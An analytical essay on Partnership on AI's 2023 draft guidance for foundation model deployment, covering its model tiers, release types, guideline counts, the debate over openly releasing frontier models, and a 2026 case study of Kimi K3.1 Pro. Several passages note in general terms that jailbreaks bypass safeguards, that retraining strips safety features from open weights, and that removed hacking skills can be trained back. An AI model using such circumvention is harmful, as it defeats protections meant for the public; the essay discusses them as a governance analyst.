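# Partnership on AI's 2023 Draft Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment

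## What did Partnership on AI publish in October 2023, and who wrote it?

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a set of 22 voluntary guidelines for organisations that train foundation models, the large AI systems used in chatbots, image generators and many other products. Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and universities, published it on 24 October 2023. How many of the guidelines apply depends on how capable a model is and how its developer releases it.

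The October text was a draft, open for public comment until 15 January 2024. In the press release, Partnership on AI (2023) said it expected an updated version in spring 2024, but in the PDF of the draft it promised one only "later in the year". PAI made its changes in July and November 2024. People still cite the guidance under its original date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a 2023 work and links to a web page that PAI has edited since.

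Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, according to its timeline. Apple joined a year later. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and it treats its main corporate funding as charitable gifts for general use, which donors cannot tie to a particular project. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

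PAI looks much less corporate by number of members. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 119 partner organisations, 74 of them as civil society, 26 as academic and 19 as industry. (OpenAI is listed as civil society, presumably because a non-profit controlled it.) Leibowicz (2025), who worked on PAI's projects on AI-generated media, acknowledges in *Regulating Reality* that some critics have found PAI too close to industry, but replies that many civil society partners actively want to work with companies and that most bodies of this kind face the same tension. That reply is fair but incomplete, because companies that train foundation models help to fund and govern PAI, and PAI was writing this guidance for them.

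### Foundation models and their providers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes a common definition of a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. PAI defines foundation models more loosely, as models with "generally applicable functions" that are meant for use in many contexts. PAI's definition doesn't fully fit the draft, because the lowest of the draft's three capability tiers includes models for a single narrow task, such as generating music.

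PAI uses "model provider" to mean an organisation that trains a foundation model others may build on. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the provider and the bank is an application developer. A table in the draft also lists the firms that supply chips, cloud services or training data, and the people who use the finished product or are affected by it. The draft's advice is only for providers, including advice on the chatbots and other interfaces they offer for their own models.

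On the guidance's website, also titled *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, PAI gives three reasons for this choice. Providers have an outsized impact on everyone else because they build the underlying systems. They also had little guidance from regulators or shared industry practice. Finally, there was momentum in 2023, with many parties interested in writing such norms. Only the first reason concerns where harm comes from. The other two explain why PAI thought the work was worth doing at that time.

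The choice has a drawback, because many harms depend on how a model is used. PAI separates model risk, such as bias in the training data or vulnerability to attacks, from application risk, which arises when somebody puts the model into a product. A provider can test for bias before release but cannot know that a bank will later use the model to turn down loan applications. The draft therefore covers only some application risks, by asking providers to give developers documentation on safe use and to disclose synthetic media. PAI adds that application developers still need to evaluate their own uses, but the draft has no guidelines for doing so.

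### From "Shared Protocols" to the London launch

The work began in 2022 with PAI's Safety Critical AI Steering Committee, a group of outside experts. PAI's accounts differ slightly on when the committee started. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, from the summer of 2023, PAI says it formed the committee in December 2022. In *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, from April 2023, it says the committee had already been meeting for six months, which would mean it started in about October. Members came from Anthropic, DeepMind, IBM and Meta, and from non-corporate organizations including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto.

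PAI decided to start with deployment, meaning the steps between developing a model and making it available to people. It reasoned that the way a model is released affects how far it spreads and what effects it later has, and that these steps include the chance to halt a release. It also argued that voluntary norms deserved consideration because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects. This is a decent argument for rules that PAI can revise quickly, but a weaker one for making them voluntary, since the unknown effects might also turn out to be severe.

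Drafting formally began in mid-April 2023 at a workshop that IBM co-hosted and that brought together dozens of experts. The document's working title was then "Shared Protocols". In July PAI set up a dedicated working group, and its board consulted experts in public policy, civil rights, media and labour, among other fields. By then PAI had announced that a first version would come out for comment in October, so the working group had roughly three months. The later name, "Guidance", suits the text better, because a protocol is carried out step by step and PAI wrote that the guidelines were not meant as comprehensive instructions for implementation.

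PAI released the draft at its first Policy Forum, held in London on 24 and 25 October. The forum was part of the AI Fringe, a series of independent events around the British government's AI Safety Summit, as PAI had announced in *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*. The summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. PAI clearly timed the release for the summit, since the press release's headline presents the guidance as a help to AI governance "ahead of" it. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, chaired a roundtable at Bletchley on what national policymakers should do, and afterwards asked again for comments on the draft in a blog post, *UK AI Safety Summit*.

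### Beside the White House commitments

Model providers had already made public promises that year. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, made nearly identical commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised, for example, to test their systems before release with some help from independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

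PAI welcomed the July announcement and said more voices were needed to turn the commitments into guardrails with accountability. The companies had promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. PAI's draft goes into more detail, asking for a "key ingredient list" that can include a model's computing power, size, architecture and approach to training data. It also covers issues the White House list leaves out, such as the treatment of data labelers and the environmental impact of training.

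Neither the White House text nor PAI's draft had legal force. Fifteen named companies made the promises in the White House text, so anyone could compare those promises with what each company later did. Nobody can hold a company to PAI's draft in that way, because no company undertook to follow it.

### The working group

PAI credits the leadership of the drafting to Madhulika Srikumar, its lead for AI safety, and names fifteen working group members, Srikumar included:

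| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies (8) | Joslyn Barnhart (Google DeepMind), Jerremy Holland (Apple), Reena Jana (Google), Jared Mueller (Anthropic), Joshua New (IBM), David Robinson (OpenAI), Harrison Rudolph (Meta), Jessica Young (Microsoft) |
| Research and civil society bodies (5) | Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Carolyn Ashurst (Alan Turing Institute), Anthony M. Barrett (Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity), Yolanda Lannquist (The Future Society), Andrew Strait (Ada Lovelace Institute) |
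| PAI (2) | Kasia Chmielinski, Madhulika Srikumar |

Companies held a narrow majority, though they make up less than a fifth of the coalition's partners. Seven of the eight company members worked for firms that had made White House commitments in the preceding months (the exception was Apple). The people who helped shape the draft therefore came largely from the organisations it was meant for.

There is a good case for involving AI companies in the drafting, because much of the practical knowledge about testing and releasing large models sat inside a few of them, and PAI said it wanted providers to share their internal practices. The risk is that companies will prefer a minimum standard they already meet. PAI does not say who contributed what, so we can't tell from the list of names whether companies shared their knowledge or steered the draft towards such a standard. Nobody on the list came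 from a trade union or a news organisation, although the draft has advice on both labour and synthetic media.

Holland, of Apple, became chair of PAI's board in 2023 and was also one of the fifteen people on the list. This is a little awkward because PAI says its directors do not decide the substance of individual projects, so that founding companies cannot dictate what it recommends. Holland could contribute to the text without deciding what went in it, but the board and the project were less separate than the policy suggests.

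Beyond the working group, PAI says it worked with people from more than 40 institutions. Its annual report for the same year puts the number at more than 50. The working group list and PAI's descriptions of the steering committee together name sixteen, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, so most of the institutions in either count are unnamed. PAI also asks readers not to take the text as representing the views of individual contributors or their organisations, so an employee's help with the draft does not mean that OpenAI or the Ada Lovelace Institute endorsed it.

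### Supporters and commenters

The press release includes eight statements of support, and the website has ten. All ten come from people with a role at PAI. Six were members of its board: Joelle Pineau of Meta, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Lama Nachman of Intel, Jatin Aythora of the BBC, and Holland. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU and Wafa Ben-Hassine of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, sat on the steering committee, and Anderljung and Jana belonged to the working group. These statements are probably the more than ten "endorsements" of the guidance that PAI claims in its annual report.

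These statements help explain what insiders hoped for. Pineau praised the draft as a framework for releasing models openly, though this is odd given what it recommends for the most capable ones. Bhandari began with the caveat that updated regulation of documented harms was urgently needed, and valued the draft mainly for the stage before a model has a particular use that existing rules would clearly cover. The statements were issued with the draft or in support of it, so they are not independent reviews. They are also separate from the public comments, which came from people who answered PAI's invitation to criticise the text.

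PAI emailed that invitation to its partners on the day of the launch and asked them to pass it on. The next day, Singer (2023), writing from an Apple address, forwarded it to a public mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. Singer added only "FYI", so the message shows that the invitation circulated beyond PAI's partners, but not what anyone thought of the draft.

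### A voluntary text with promises attached

PAI described the guidelines as a basis for "voluntary action" that would complement regulation and was "not intended to replace" it. The draft has no signature process, inspector or penalty. By contrast, eighteen organisations had signed up as supporters of PAI's February 2023 framework for synthetic media by the time of the annual report, and PAI was collecting case studies from them on how they applied it. For the foundation model guidance, the same report gives the number of endorsements and citations, but not the number of organisations that had agreed to use it.

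*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, calls industry self-regulation an important first step but says it is unlikely to be enough for the most capable models without government intervention. Anderljung and Barnhart, both members of PAI's working group, were two of its lead authors, and Horvitz was a co-author, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. Anderljung and his colleagues do see a use for guidance like PAI's. Developers can try out safety practices with civil society and academia, the better practices can become standards, and governments can later make those standards mandatory. On this view, it matters less that the draft was not binding in 2023 than whether anyone tested its advice and recorded the results.

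PAI promised four next steps. It would bring together a group to apply the framework in practice, with yearly case examples or analysis through a public reporting process. It would offer tactical options for carrying out the key guidelines. It would explore how to divide responsibility across the value chain, meaning all the actors between a model's training and its use, a question that the focus on providers had left open. And it would keep its categories of models and releases up to date. The public reporting was the most demanding step because it would have given outsiders a way to see whether providers followed the advice. PAI set no deadline for it and named no company that had agreed to take part.

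## How does the draft decide what a provider should do?

A provider fills out a form on the guidance's website, choosing one of three model types and one of four release types and saying whether the release is a major update to an existing model. The website then lists the guidelines for that model type and release type, with detailed practices for meeting each one.

Partnership on AI's October 2023 PDF lists the 22 guidelines with a short description of each, but the detailed practices are on the website. The category tests and practices below follow the website as it stood in July 2026, so some of the wording may be newer than the draft, though probably not much. In a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Partnership on AI (2024) quoted the test for the highest tier and the advice on releasing such models openly. PAI wrote that submission before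 it revised the guidance, and the website still has the same wording. A blogger at timboucher.ca who tried the form soon after the launch got the same advice. The website's examples also still include Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in February 2024.

### Three model types

The lowest tier, "specialized narrow purpose", is for models that do one narrow task, have little use elsewhere and carry a lower risk of misuse. PAI's only example is a model that generates music.

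The middle tier, "advanced narrow and general purpose", is much broader. It covers models that can make text, audio or video that people struggle to tell from the real thing, and models that someone could misuse for impersonation, disinformation or a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It also covers models that work across many contexts or handle several kinds of media. Partnership on AI's examples include text-to-speech and code generation, as well as GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. A biology model can be in this tier even if it does only one thing, because Partnership on AI didn't want to treat size or generality as the only sign of risk.

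The highest tier, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", is for cutting-edge general-purpose models. PAI gives four signs of one:

- It has significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art.
- Its size or computing power greatly exceeds current standards.
- It shows self-learning abilities beyond those of current AI.
- People can use it, through interfaces the provider has released, to carry out commands or act directly in the real world.

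PAI's only example for this tier is "extremely large multimodal models", and it names no specific model. It put GPT-4, which was among the most capable models on the market in October 2023, in the middle tier. Going by PAI's examples, the draft's strictest advice was for models that nobody had released yet.

A model needs only one of a tier's signs to fit that tier, so it can fit two tiers at once. PAI tells the provider to choose the higher one. A text-to-speech model does one narrow task, which fits the lowest tier, but it can also imitate a real person's voice, so it goes in the middle tier. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the lowest tier nearly empty. Music generators are the only specialized models PAI mentions, and one that could fake a song by a living singer would also have to move up.

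The frontier test is harder to apply. Three of the four signs compare a model with its current competition, so a model can leave the frontier tier when rivals catch up, even though it is as dangerous as before. The other sign is the ability to act in the world, which PAI labels "agentic AI" in a November 2024 checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A cheap assistant that can send emails and buy train tickets has that ability. Taken literally, this sign would put many ordinary products of 2026 in a tier that PAI meant for the most advanced models.

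### Four release types and an update

With open access, the public gets at least the model weights, and perhaps the code and training data too. With restricted access, people can use the model only through an interface that the provider controls, such as a chat website or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). With closed development, only the provider's staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release presents a concept, a demonstration or an adapted version of an existing model, and would typically need much more work before anyone could sell it.

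The research category overlaps with the other three because it depends on the purpose of a release, while the others depend on who can access the model. A university lab that publishes the weights of an experimental chatbot could reasonably choose either open access, which has 19 guidelines, or research release, which has 10. PAI's rule about choosing the higher category covers only model types, so a provider in this position can choose the release category with fewer guidelines.

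A provider that plans to release a model in phases chooses the current phase and returns to the form for the next one. The provider also says whether the release is a major update, meaning one that greatly expands what the model can do, brings new risks or opens up new uses. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. Updated models get the same guidelines as new ones, plus a recommendation that the provider revisit them "as appropriate".

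### The guidelines and their two levels

The 2023 PDF groups the 22 guidelines by stage:

| Stage | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Research and development (5) | Scan for new risks; develop and release in small steps; find security weaknesses; produce a "pre-systems card"; set up risk management |
| Pre-deployment (6) | Evaluate the model internally; let outsiders evaluate it; carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); report publicly on its impacts and "key ingredients"; write documentation for developers; set up safeguards against unsafe uses |
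| Post-deployment (4) | Monitor the model; report incidents; decide when to withdraw it; help develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact (7) | Support inspection by third parties; treat data workers fairly; assess human rights impacts; provide channels for feedback; measure environmental impacts; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe labour market risks |

On the website, most guidelines include baseline practices, which are PAI's suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. For the people who label training data, for example, the baseline includes pay above the local living wage, and a recommended practice is to survey all workers about how to improve their conditions.

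Most of the baseline practices are vaguer than the living wage, which an outsider could check against a number. For incident reporting, a provider should notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria", but PAI doesn't supply the criteria and notes that practice is still emerging. A company could meet many of the guidelines on paper by setting up a process, regardless of its quality.

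The split between baseline and recommended practices is also odd in places. If a provider offers a music generator through an API, the baseline includes giving third parties enough information to audit the model and its data. The same practice is only recommended for GPT-4 behind an API, but it is part of the baseline again for a frontier model. It's hard to see why PAI would want a stricter minimum for the music generator than for GPT-4, so this may be an oversight.

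### Pre-systems cards and key ingredients

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and its limitations. PAI's "pre-systems card" is a similar document that a provider writes before research begins. At a minimum, it describes the development team and sets out the provider's plans for training data, testing, safety evaluations and responsible AI. Writing the plans down early could make it harder for the provider to lower its standards later, when it has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it.

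The card works as disclosure only if someone outside the company sees it. PAI describes the guideline as one about disclosure, but the baseline is to submit the card to regulators "where required", and sharing it with independent experts is only a recommended practice. Where no regulator requires a card, a provider could meet the baseline with a document that nobody outside the company ever reads.

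PAI also recommends that providers write a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. PAI wants the argument unusually early, before there is a finished model to test. The evidence would have to come from forecasts and smaller models, so the case would be weaker than one for an aircraft, but it would still make a company explain why it thinks going ahead is reasonable.

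The website seems to have an editing mistake. For frontier models in closed development, the text about pre-systems cards appears under the heading on security vulnerabilities. Partnership on AI's 2024 checklist for the same combination has ordinary security advice under that heading and no pre-systems card. It's unclear whether the mistake goes back to 2023. A company that relied on the website would miss the security guideline for unreleased frontier models, which may be the models thieves most want to steal.

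No single item on the public "key ingredient list" is compulsory, because PAI only describes what the list "can include". The list for less capable models includes documentation of the dataset. For frontier models, PAI omits this item and lets providers withhold information if sharing it carries "sufficient risk of harm". The exception is reasonable because details of a powerful model could help someone copy or misuse it. But PAI doesn't define sufficient risk, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep these details secret.

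The guideline on labour market risks is about people whose jobs a finished model might threaten. It applies only to frontier models in restricted release. After consulting experts and affected communities, the provider sets thresholds for when the risks are severe enough to disclose. It then assesses the likely risks, shares its findings and methods, and updates the thresholds as the technology changes. PAI suggests no figure for the thresholds, so a company could set them high enough to avoid ever disclosing anything.

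### The risk map

The PDF also maps sixteen risks that PAI wanted the guidance to address. One axis separates model risks from application risks, and the other separates known risks from speculative ones. Known risks are those people understand reasonably well, usually from evidence or experience with similar models. Speculative risks are hypothetical, or have not been observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly. PAI also labels each risk as a malicious use, a societal risk or something else.

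In the Partnership on AI press release, Srikumar said the guidance "bridges different outlooks on risks" in the AI science and ethics communities. The map does list bias, toxic content and the treatment of data workers alongside cyberattacks and help with bioweapons, without ranking them. However, it leaves out loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. This is surprising in guidance with a frontier tier, because loss of control is one of the main worries of people who work on frontier safety. PAI does caution that the map doesn't cover every risk.

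The map doesn't affect which guidelines a provider gets. A provider doesn't have to state on the form which of the sixteen risks its model poses, and PAI doesn't match the risks to the guidelines. A voice-cloning tool, where the obvious danger is fraud, therefore gets the same guidelines as an advanced biology model, where the obvious danger is weapons, if their makers release them in the same way.

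### Does the guidance grow with availability?

A count of the guidelines on the website gives these totals:

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | 0 | 22 | 8 | 13 |

Five guidelines appear in every pairing that has any: scanning for new risks, security, risk management, internal evaluation and the treatment of data workers.

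Partnership on AI says in the PDF that the guidelines are "more extensive for more capable models and more available release types". The part about capability is mostly true. In each column, the number of guidelines rises or stays level as models become more capable, except that it falls to zero for open frontier models.

The claim about availability holds only up to restricted access. In every row, the number of guidelines rises from closed development to research release and again to restricted access. Open access makes a model available to the most people, but the number never rises from restricted to open access. It goes from 11 to 10 for specialized models, stays at 19 for advanced ones, and drops from 22 to zero for frontier ones.

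The number of baseline practices also falls, from 25 to 21 for specialized models and from 48 to 47 for advanced ones, so the claim doesn't hold even if "more extensive" refers to the detail under each heading.

Open models probably have a shorter list because many of the practices work only while a provider still controls its model. A provider can suspend a customer's access to an API, but it can't take back weights that the customer has downloaded. Because the length of a list partly reflects how much the provider can still do, it is a poor guide to risk, and a shorter list doesn't mean that PAI thought open models were safer.

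This doesn't explain every gap. The draft drops one guideline for specialized models under open access, the one on third-party inspection. Outsiders can examine published weights without the provider's help, but auditors would still need help to examine any training data the provider keeps private. The draft also has a separate red-teaming guideline for frontier models in closed development but none for those in a research release, which would usually reach more people.

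### One chatbot, three answers

Suppose a company has built a general-purpose chatbot about as capable as its competitors' and offers it through an API. The draft classes this as an advanced model with restricted access and gives the company 19 guidelines. To prevent unsafe uses, the company should build in safety features, publish terms of use, check who its customers are, limit how fast they can send requests and filter content. It should also keep checking whether these controls work, including against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). After release, it should monitor the chatbot for misuse and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it.

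A year later the company decides to publish the weights. It chooses open access on the form this time and gets the same 19 headings, with quite different practices under some of them. The company should now replace identity checks and rate limits with a licence that prohibits harmful uses and safety features that users can't easily remove or bypass. Before release, its red team should try to undo those features, for example by training the model further. Monitoring now means following what users say on forums and sites such as GitHub. The company can stop hosting the model or change the licence, but PAI acknowledges that the company will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others have built with the weights.

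These controls are weaker, and one of them may be impossible. The draft's minimum for an open advanced model includes safety features that are hard to remove, but the draft doesn't show that anyone knows how to build them. In its 2024 checklist for such models, also titled *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, PAI acknowledges that people can get around these features by retraining a model and that licences are hard to enforce.

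Now suppose the chatbot is well ahead of anything else on the market, so the company has to classify it as a frontier model. If the company offers the model only through an API, all 22 guidelines apply, and the number of baseline practices rises from 48 to 63. Eleven of the fifteen extra practices come from three new guidelines, under which the company should write a pre-systems card, disclose severe labour market risks, and develop the model in steps. Developing it in steps means forecasting its capabilities, starting with a smaller version, testing for risks along the way, and trying the model out in limited settings before a full release.

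The other four extra practices fall under headings that already applied to the company. Two are the auditing practices that the draft only recommends for an advanced model. The other two are to disclose possible environmental and labour impacts, and to protect the model against leaks when outsiders test it. PAI also strengthens some existing practices, so that outside evaluators should get enough access, computing power and time to do their work before release.

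If the company instead wants to publish the weights of its frontier chatbot, the website gives it no guidelines, only two short paragraphs. These advise it to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open release only once it has established confidence in its risk management.

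## Why did the draft advise against open release of frontier models?

Partnership on AI's draft advised against open release of frontier models because they may have unprecedented abilities that nobody has tested enough in use, which makes it uncertain how people might misuse them or how they would affect society. The draft also says open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated", as practices and norms mature.

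Partnership on AI (PAI) sounds slightly more willing to accept open release in its list of the guidance's key features, which appears in both the October 2023 PDF and the website. There it recommends restricted access "initially until adequate safeguards are demonstrated", which seems to imply that adequate safeguards would be enough to justify open access. In the two paragraphs of advice, safeguards only make open access possible. PAI doesn't explain in either place what makes a safeguard adequate, who decides, or how long the restricted stage should last. A company could therefore call its safeguards adequate after a week if it was keen to publish, or never do so if it preferred to sell access.

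The draft has no guidance on safer release for providers that publish a frontier model's weights anyway. PAI may have worried that a checklist would look like approval. But documentation and fair pay for data workers matter as much for an open frontier model as for a weaker one, and PAI's guidelines for weaker open models cover both.

### The case for waiting

PAI gives more of its reasoning in a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency then preparing a report on open models for the president. PAI argues that a frontier model's dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that nobody can reverse the release of weights, and that open models are hard to monitor after release. It also quotes *Frontier AI Regulation* on how hard it is to stop misuse once a model is released.

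Suppose a company learns three months after release that its model can break into the software that runs power stations. The company can add a filter, cut off customers or withdraw the model the same day if the model is only available through an API. But if it has published the weights, other people have copies and can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company may not know who they are.

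This is a strong argument for caution at the start, because a provider can open up a restricted model later but can't restrict an open one. Waiting has some value even if the model turns out to be harmless. The argument weakens over time, since a provider has less left to learn after watching its model in use for a year than it had in the first month.

A provider could also follow PAI's advice on open frontier models for a year and learn little about the danger that justified the delay. API customers use the model with the provider's controls in place, so the provider learns little from their behaviour about what people would do with the weights. To learn that, it would need its red team to try to undo the safety features, which PAI asks for with open advanced models but doesn't mention in its advice on open frontier ones.

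### The Stanford brief and marginal risk

In December 2023, while PAI was still collecting comments, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief that was more favourable to openness. The brief mentions PAI once, as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models".

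That is accurate about what PAI wanted a provider to do first, but it leaves out "initially" and the condition for open release later. A reader of the brief would think PAI had ruled out open release, when it had advised delaying it. But PAI gave no test for ending the delay, so the difference could be small in practice.

The delay could also end because rivals catch up and the model drops into the advanced tier. The provider could then publish the weights without having shown that any safeguard works.

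Bommasani and colleagues base their own case on marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as search engines. If a chatbot gives out information that anyone can find on Wikipedia, for example, restricting the chatbot does little good. They found the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" for most kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | Their assessment in 2023 |
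|---|---|
| Disinformation | Spreading it is harder than writing it, so online platforms are a better place to intervene |
| Bioweapons | The information in earlier studies was already public, and an attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers may work faster, but defenders gain too |
| Spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to a victim) | The malware does the damage, and closed models can write the emails as well |
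| Voice-cloning scams | It's unclear whether they work better than ordinary scams, though closed providers can deter them by tracing users |
| Sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults | Open image models have already caused harm, and safeguards on closed models work relatively better |

Developers give up control of a model when they publish its weights, and malicious users can ignore any restrictions in the licence. Closed models' safeguards also fail under determined attack. This doesn't make open models safe, but it means the choice is between two imperfect forms of control.

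They weigh three benefits against these risks. Open models spread power, because users can decide which uses are acceptable instead of leaving it to a few companies. Open models also help research, some of which requires the weights, such as certain studies of how models work internally. Developers of open models also tend to disclose more, and scored 20 percentage points higher on average in a 2023 transparency index.

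Society would lose only some of these benefits during a temporary delay. A small business that wants a cheap customer-service assistant can usually manage with last year's model, and so can many researchers. The argument about power is harder for PAI to answer, because a rule that keeps the newest models closed gives their makers a lead over everyone else.

Bommasani and colleagues want evidence of extra risk before governments restrict open models, whereas PAI wants evidence of adequate safeguards before a provider opens a frontier model. Applied strictly, the first standard would favour release every time, because an unreleased model has no record of harm. PAI's standard has no stated threshold, so it could justify keeping a model closed forever.

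The 2023 evidence also can't settle how dangerous an openly released frontier model would be, because it came from models like Llama 2, while PAI's frontier tier was for models beyond GPT-4. PAI was strictest where there was the least evidence of harm. The best-documented harm came from image generators, which PAI put in the advanced tier and let providers release openly with guidelines. That makes sense only if PAI cared more about how bad the harm from a frontier model could be than about how much harm open models had already done.

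Two of the brief's authors share some common ground with PAI's draft. In AI Snake Oil's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, they support investing in early warning signs of future risks, and a staged rollout is one way to look for them. They object mainly to government policies that would give up the benefits of openness without reducing harm, whereas PAI's advice was voluntary.

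### Did PAI change its position in 2024?

In its NTIA submission, PAI adopted much of the Stanford argument. It said open models should face special restrictions only if they pose a higher risk than closed models or a risk that closed models don't. It also said it had endorsed an open letter supporting openness, which was led by two of its partners, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. PAI's version of marginal risk is narrower than Stanford's because it compares open models only with closed ones, not with search engines or other existing technology.

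PAI then quoted its advice on open frontier models in full and called it "consistent" with these principles. It explained that open models are different, particularly at the frontier, because their release is irreversible and they are difficult to monitor. This explanation is mostly convincing because irreversibility makes any harm that does appear much harder to stop, though it isn't a harm in itself.

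A bigger problem is that PAI told the NTIA that restrictions on open models should rest on the best available evidence, yet it gave its own advice because the evidence on frontier models is missing. The submission applies this principle not only to governments but also to "specific safety guidance", which is what PAI itself was writing. So I don't think PAI can be defended on the grounds that governments need stronger evidence to ban something than PAI needs to suggest caution.

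The submission makes the advice a little clearer. In it, PAI describes the advice as a recommendation not to release frontier models openly "without first probing" for risks and assessing how well the safeguards work. This gives providers two definite steps to take before release, but PAI doesn't say how good the results have to be. The submission explains the 2023 position without changing it or the wording of the guidance, but it also commits PAI to a standard of evidence that the position doesn't easily meet.

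### Is Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how the frontier definition applies to a current model. It was the leading open-weight model in early December 2026. Moonshot released it through its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't a frontier model by capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released.

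Other measures vary but don't rank Kimi first. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the API launched, a different Artificial Analysis score placed Kimi ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon but behind Claude Opus 5.5. PAI's test requires capabilities "significantly more advanced" than the state of the art, so a narrow lead would not have met it.

The signs about scale and self-learning don't clearly apply either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so its size isn't new, although Moonshot used much more computing power for the extra training. In one test, the model repeatedly refined a controller until a simulated human could walk for 11.2 seconds, but it was improving the controller, not itself.

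The test about acting in the real world through the provider's own products has the opposite result. Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro in its coding product, Kimi Code, and reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks. The model card for its earlier model, *Kimi K3*, describes long engineering sessions with "minimal human oversight".

On a literal reading of the draft, one sign is enough to make Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model, so Moonshot should have started with restricted access. If only the comparisons with other models counted, it would be an advanced model, and Moonshot would have 19 guidelines for releasing it openly. The literal reading therefore gives Moonshot less practical guidance for a model that PAI's rule treats as more dangerous.

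The action test also depends more on the provider's products than on the model. If Moonshot had published the same weights without an app or API, the test might not have applied, even though users could connect the model to a command line themselves. A more sensible test for an open model would be what people can readily get it to do.

The capability test has a different flaw, which is that an open model can trail the best closed one and still give people abilities they could previously get only under a company's supervision. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed leaders at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. None of them would count as frontier by that test, so PAI's advice against open release would not have applied to them on grounds of capability. When deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it is better to compare the model with those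 that are already open.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

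Whether this safeguard was adequate depends on which model Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared with. It seems to add little risk of this kind beyond DeepSeek's model, but it is far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous open model. Removing training data is also harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, though someone with the right data and enough computing power could train the skills back in.

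Moonshot did restrict access at first, but only for 12 days, and on the first day it had already announced a deadline for releasing the weights. PAI wanted providers to establish confidence in their risk management "before considering open availability", so fixing a date in advance doesn't fit the advice well. But PAI set no minimum period, and Moonshot could argue that the 12 days were a staged rollout.

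## Who commented, and what changed in 2024?

Partnership on AI (PAI) hasn't published the comments it received through the guidance's website, or said who sent them or how many there were. No commenter seems to have posted a submission online. In a July 2024 note on the website, PAI thanked "everyone who provided feedback" and said its new report responds to "focus areas" in the comments. In November it called the feedback "extensive", which could refer to the number of comments or their length.

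In its summaries, PAI mentions only requests for more guidance on open models and on companies other than model providers. It doesn't say whether anyone objected to its advice on open frontier models, but it would be surprising if nobody did, since the comment period overlapped with a public argument about open models.

Singer forwarded PAI's invitation to a web standards mailing list, but even that copy was one PAI had addressed to Holland, the chair of its own board.

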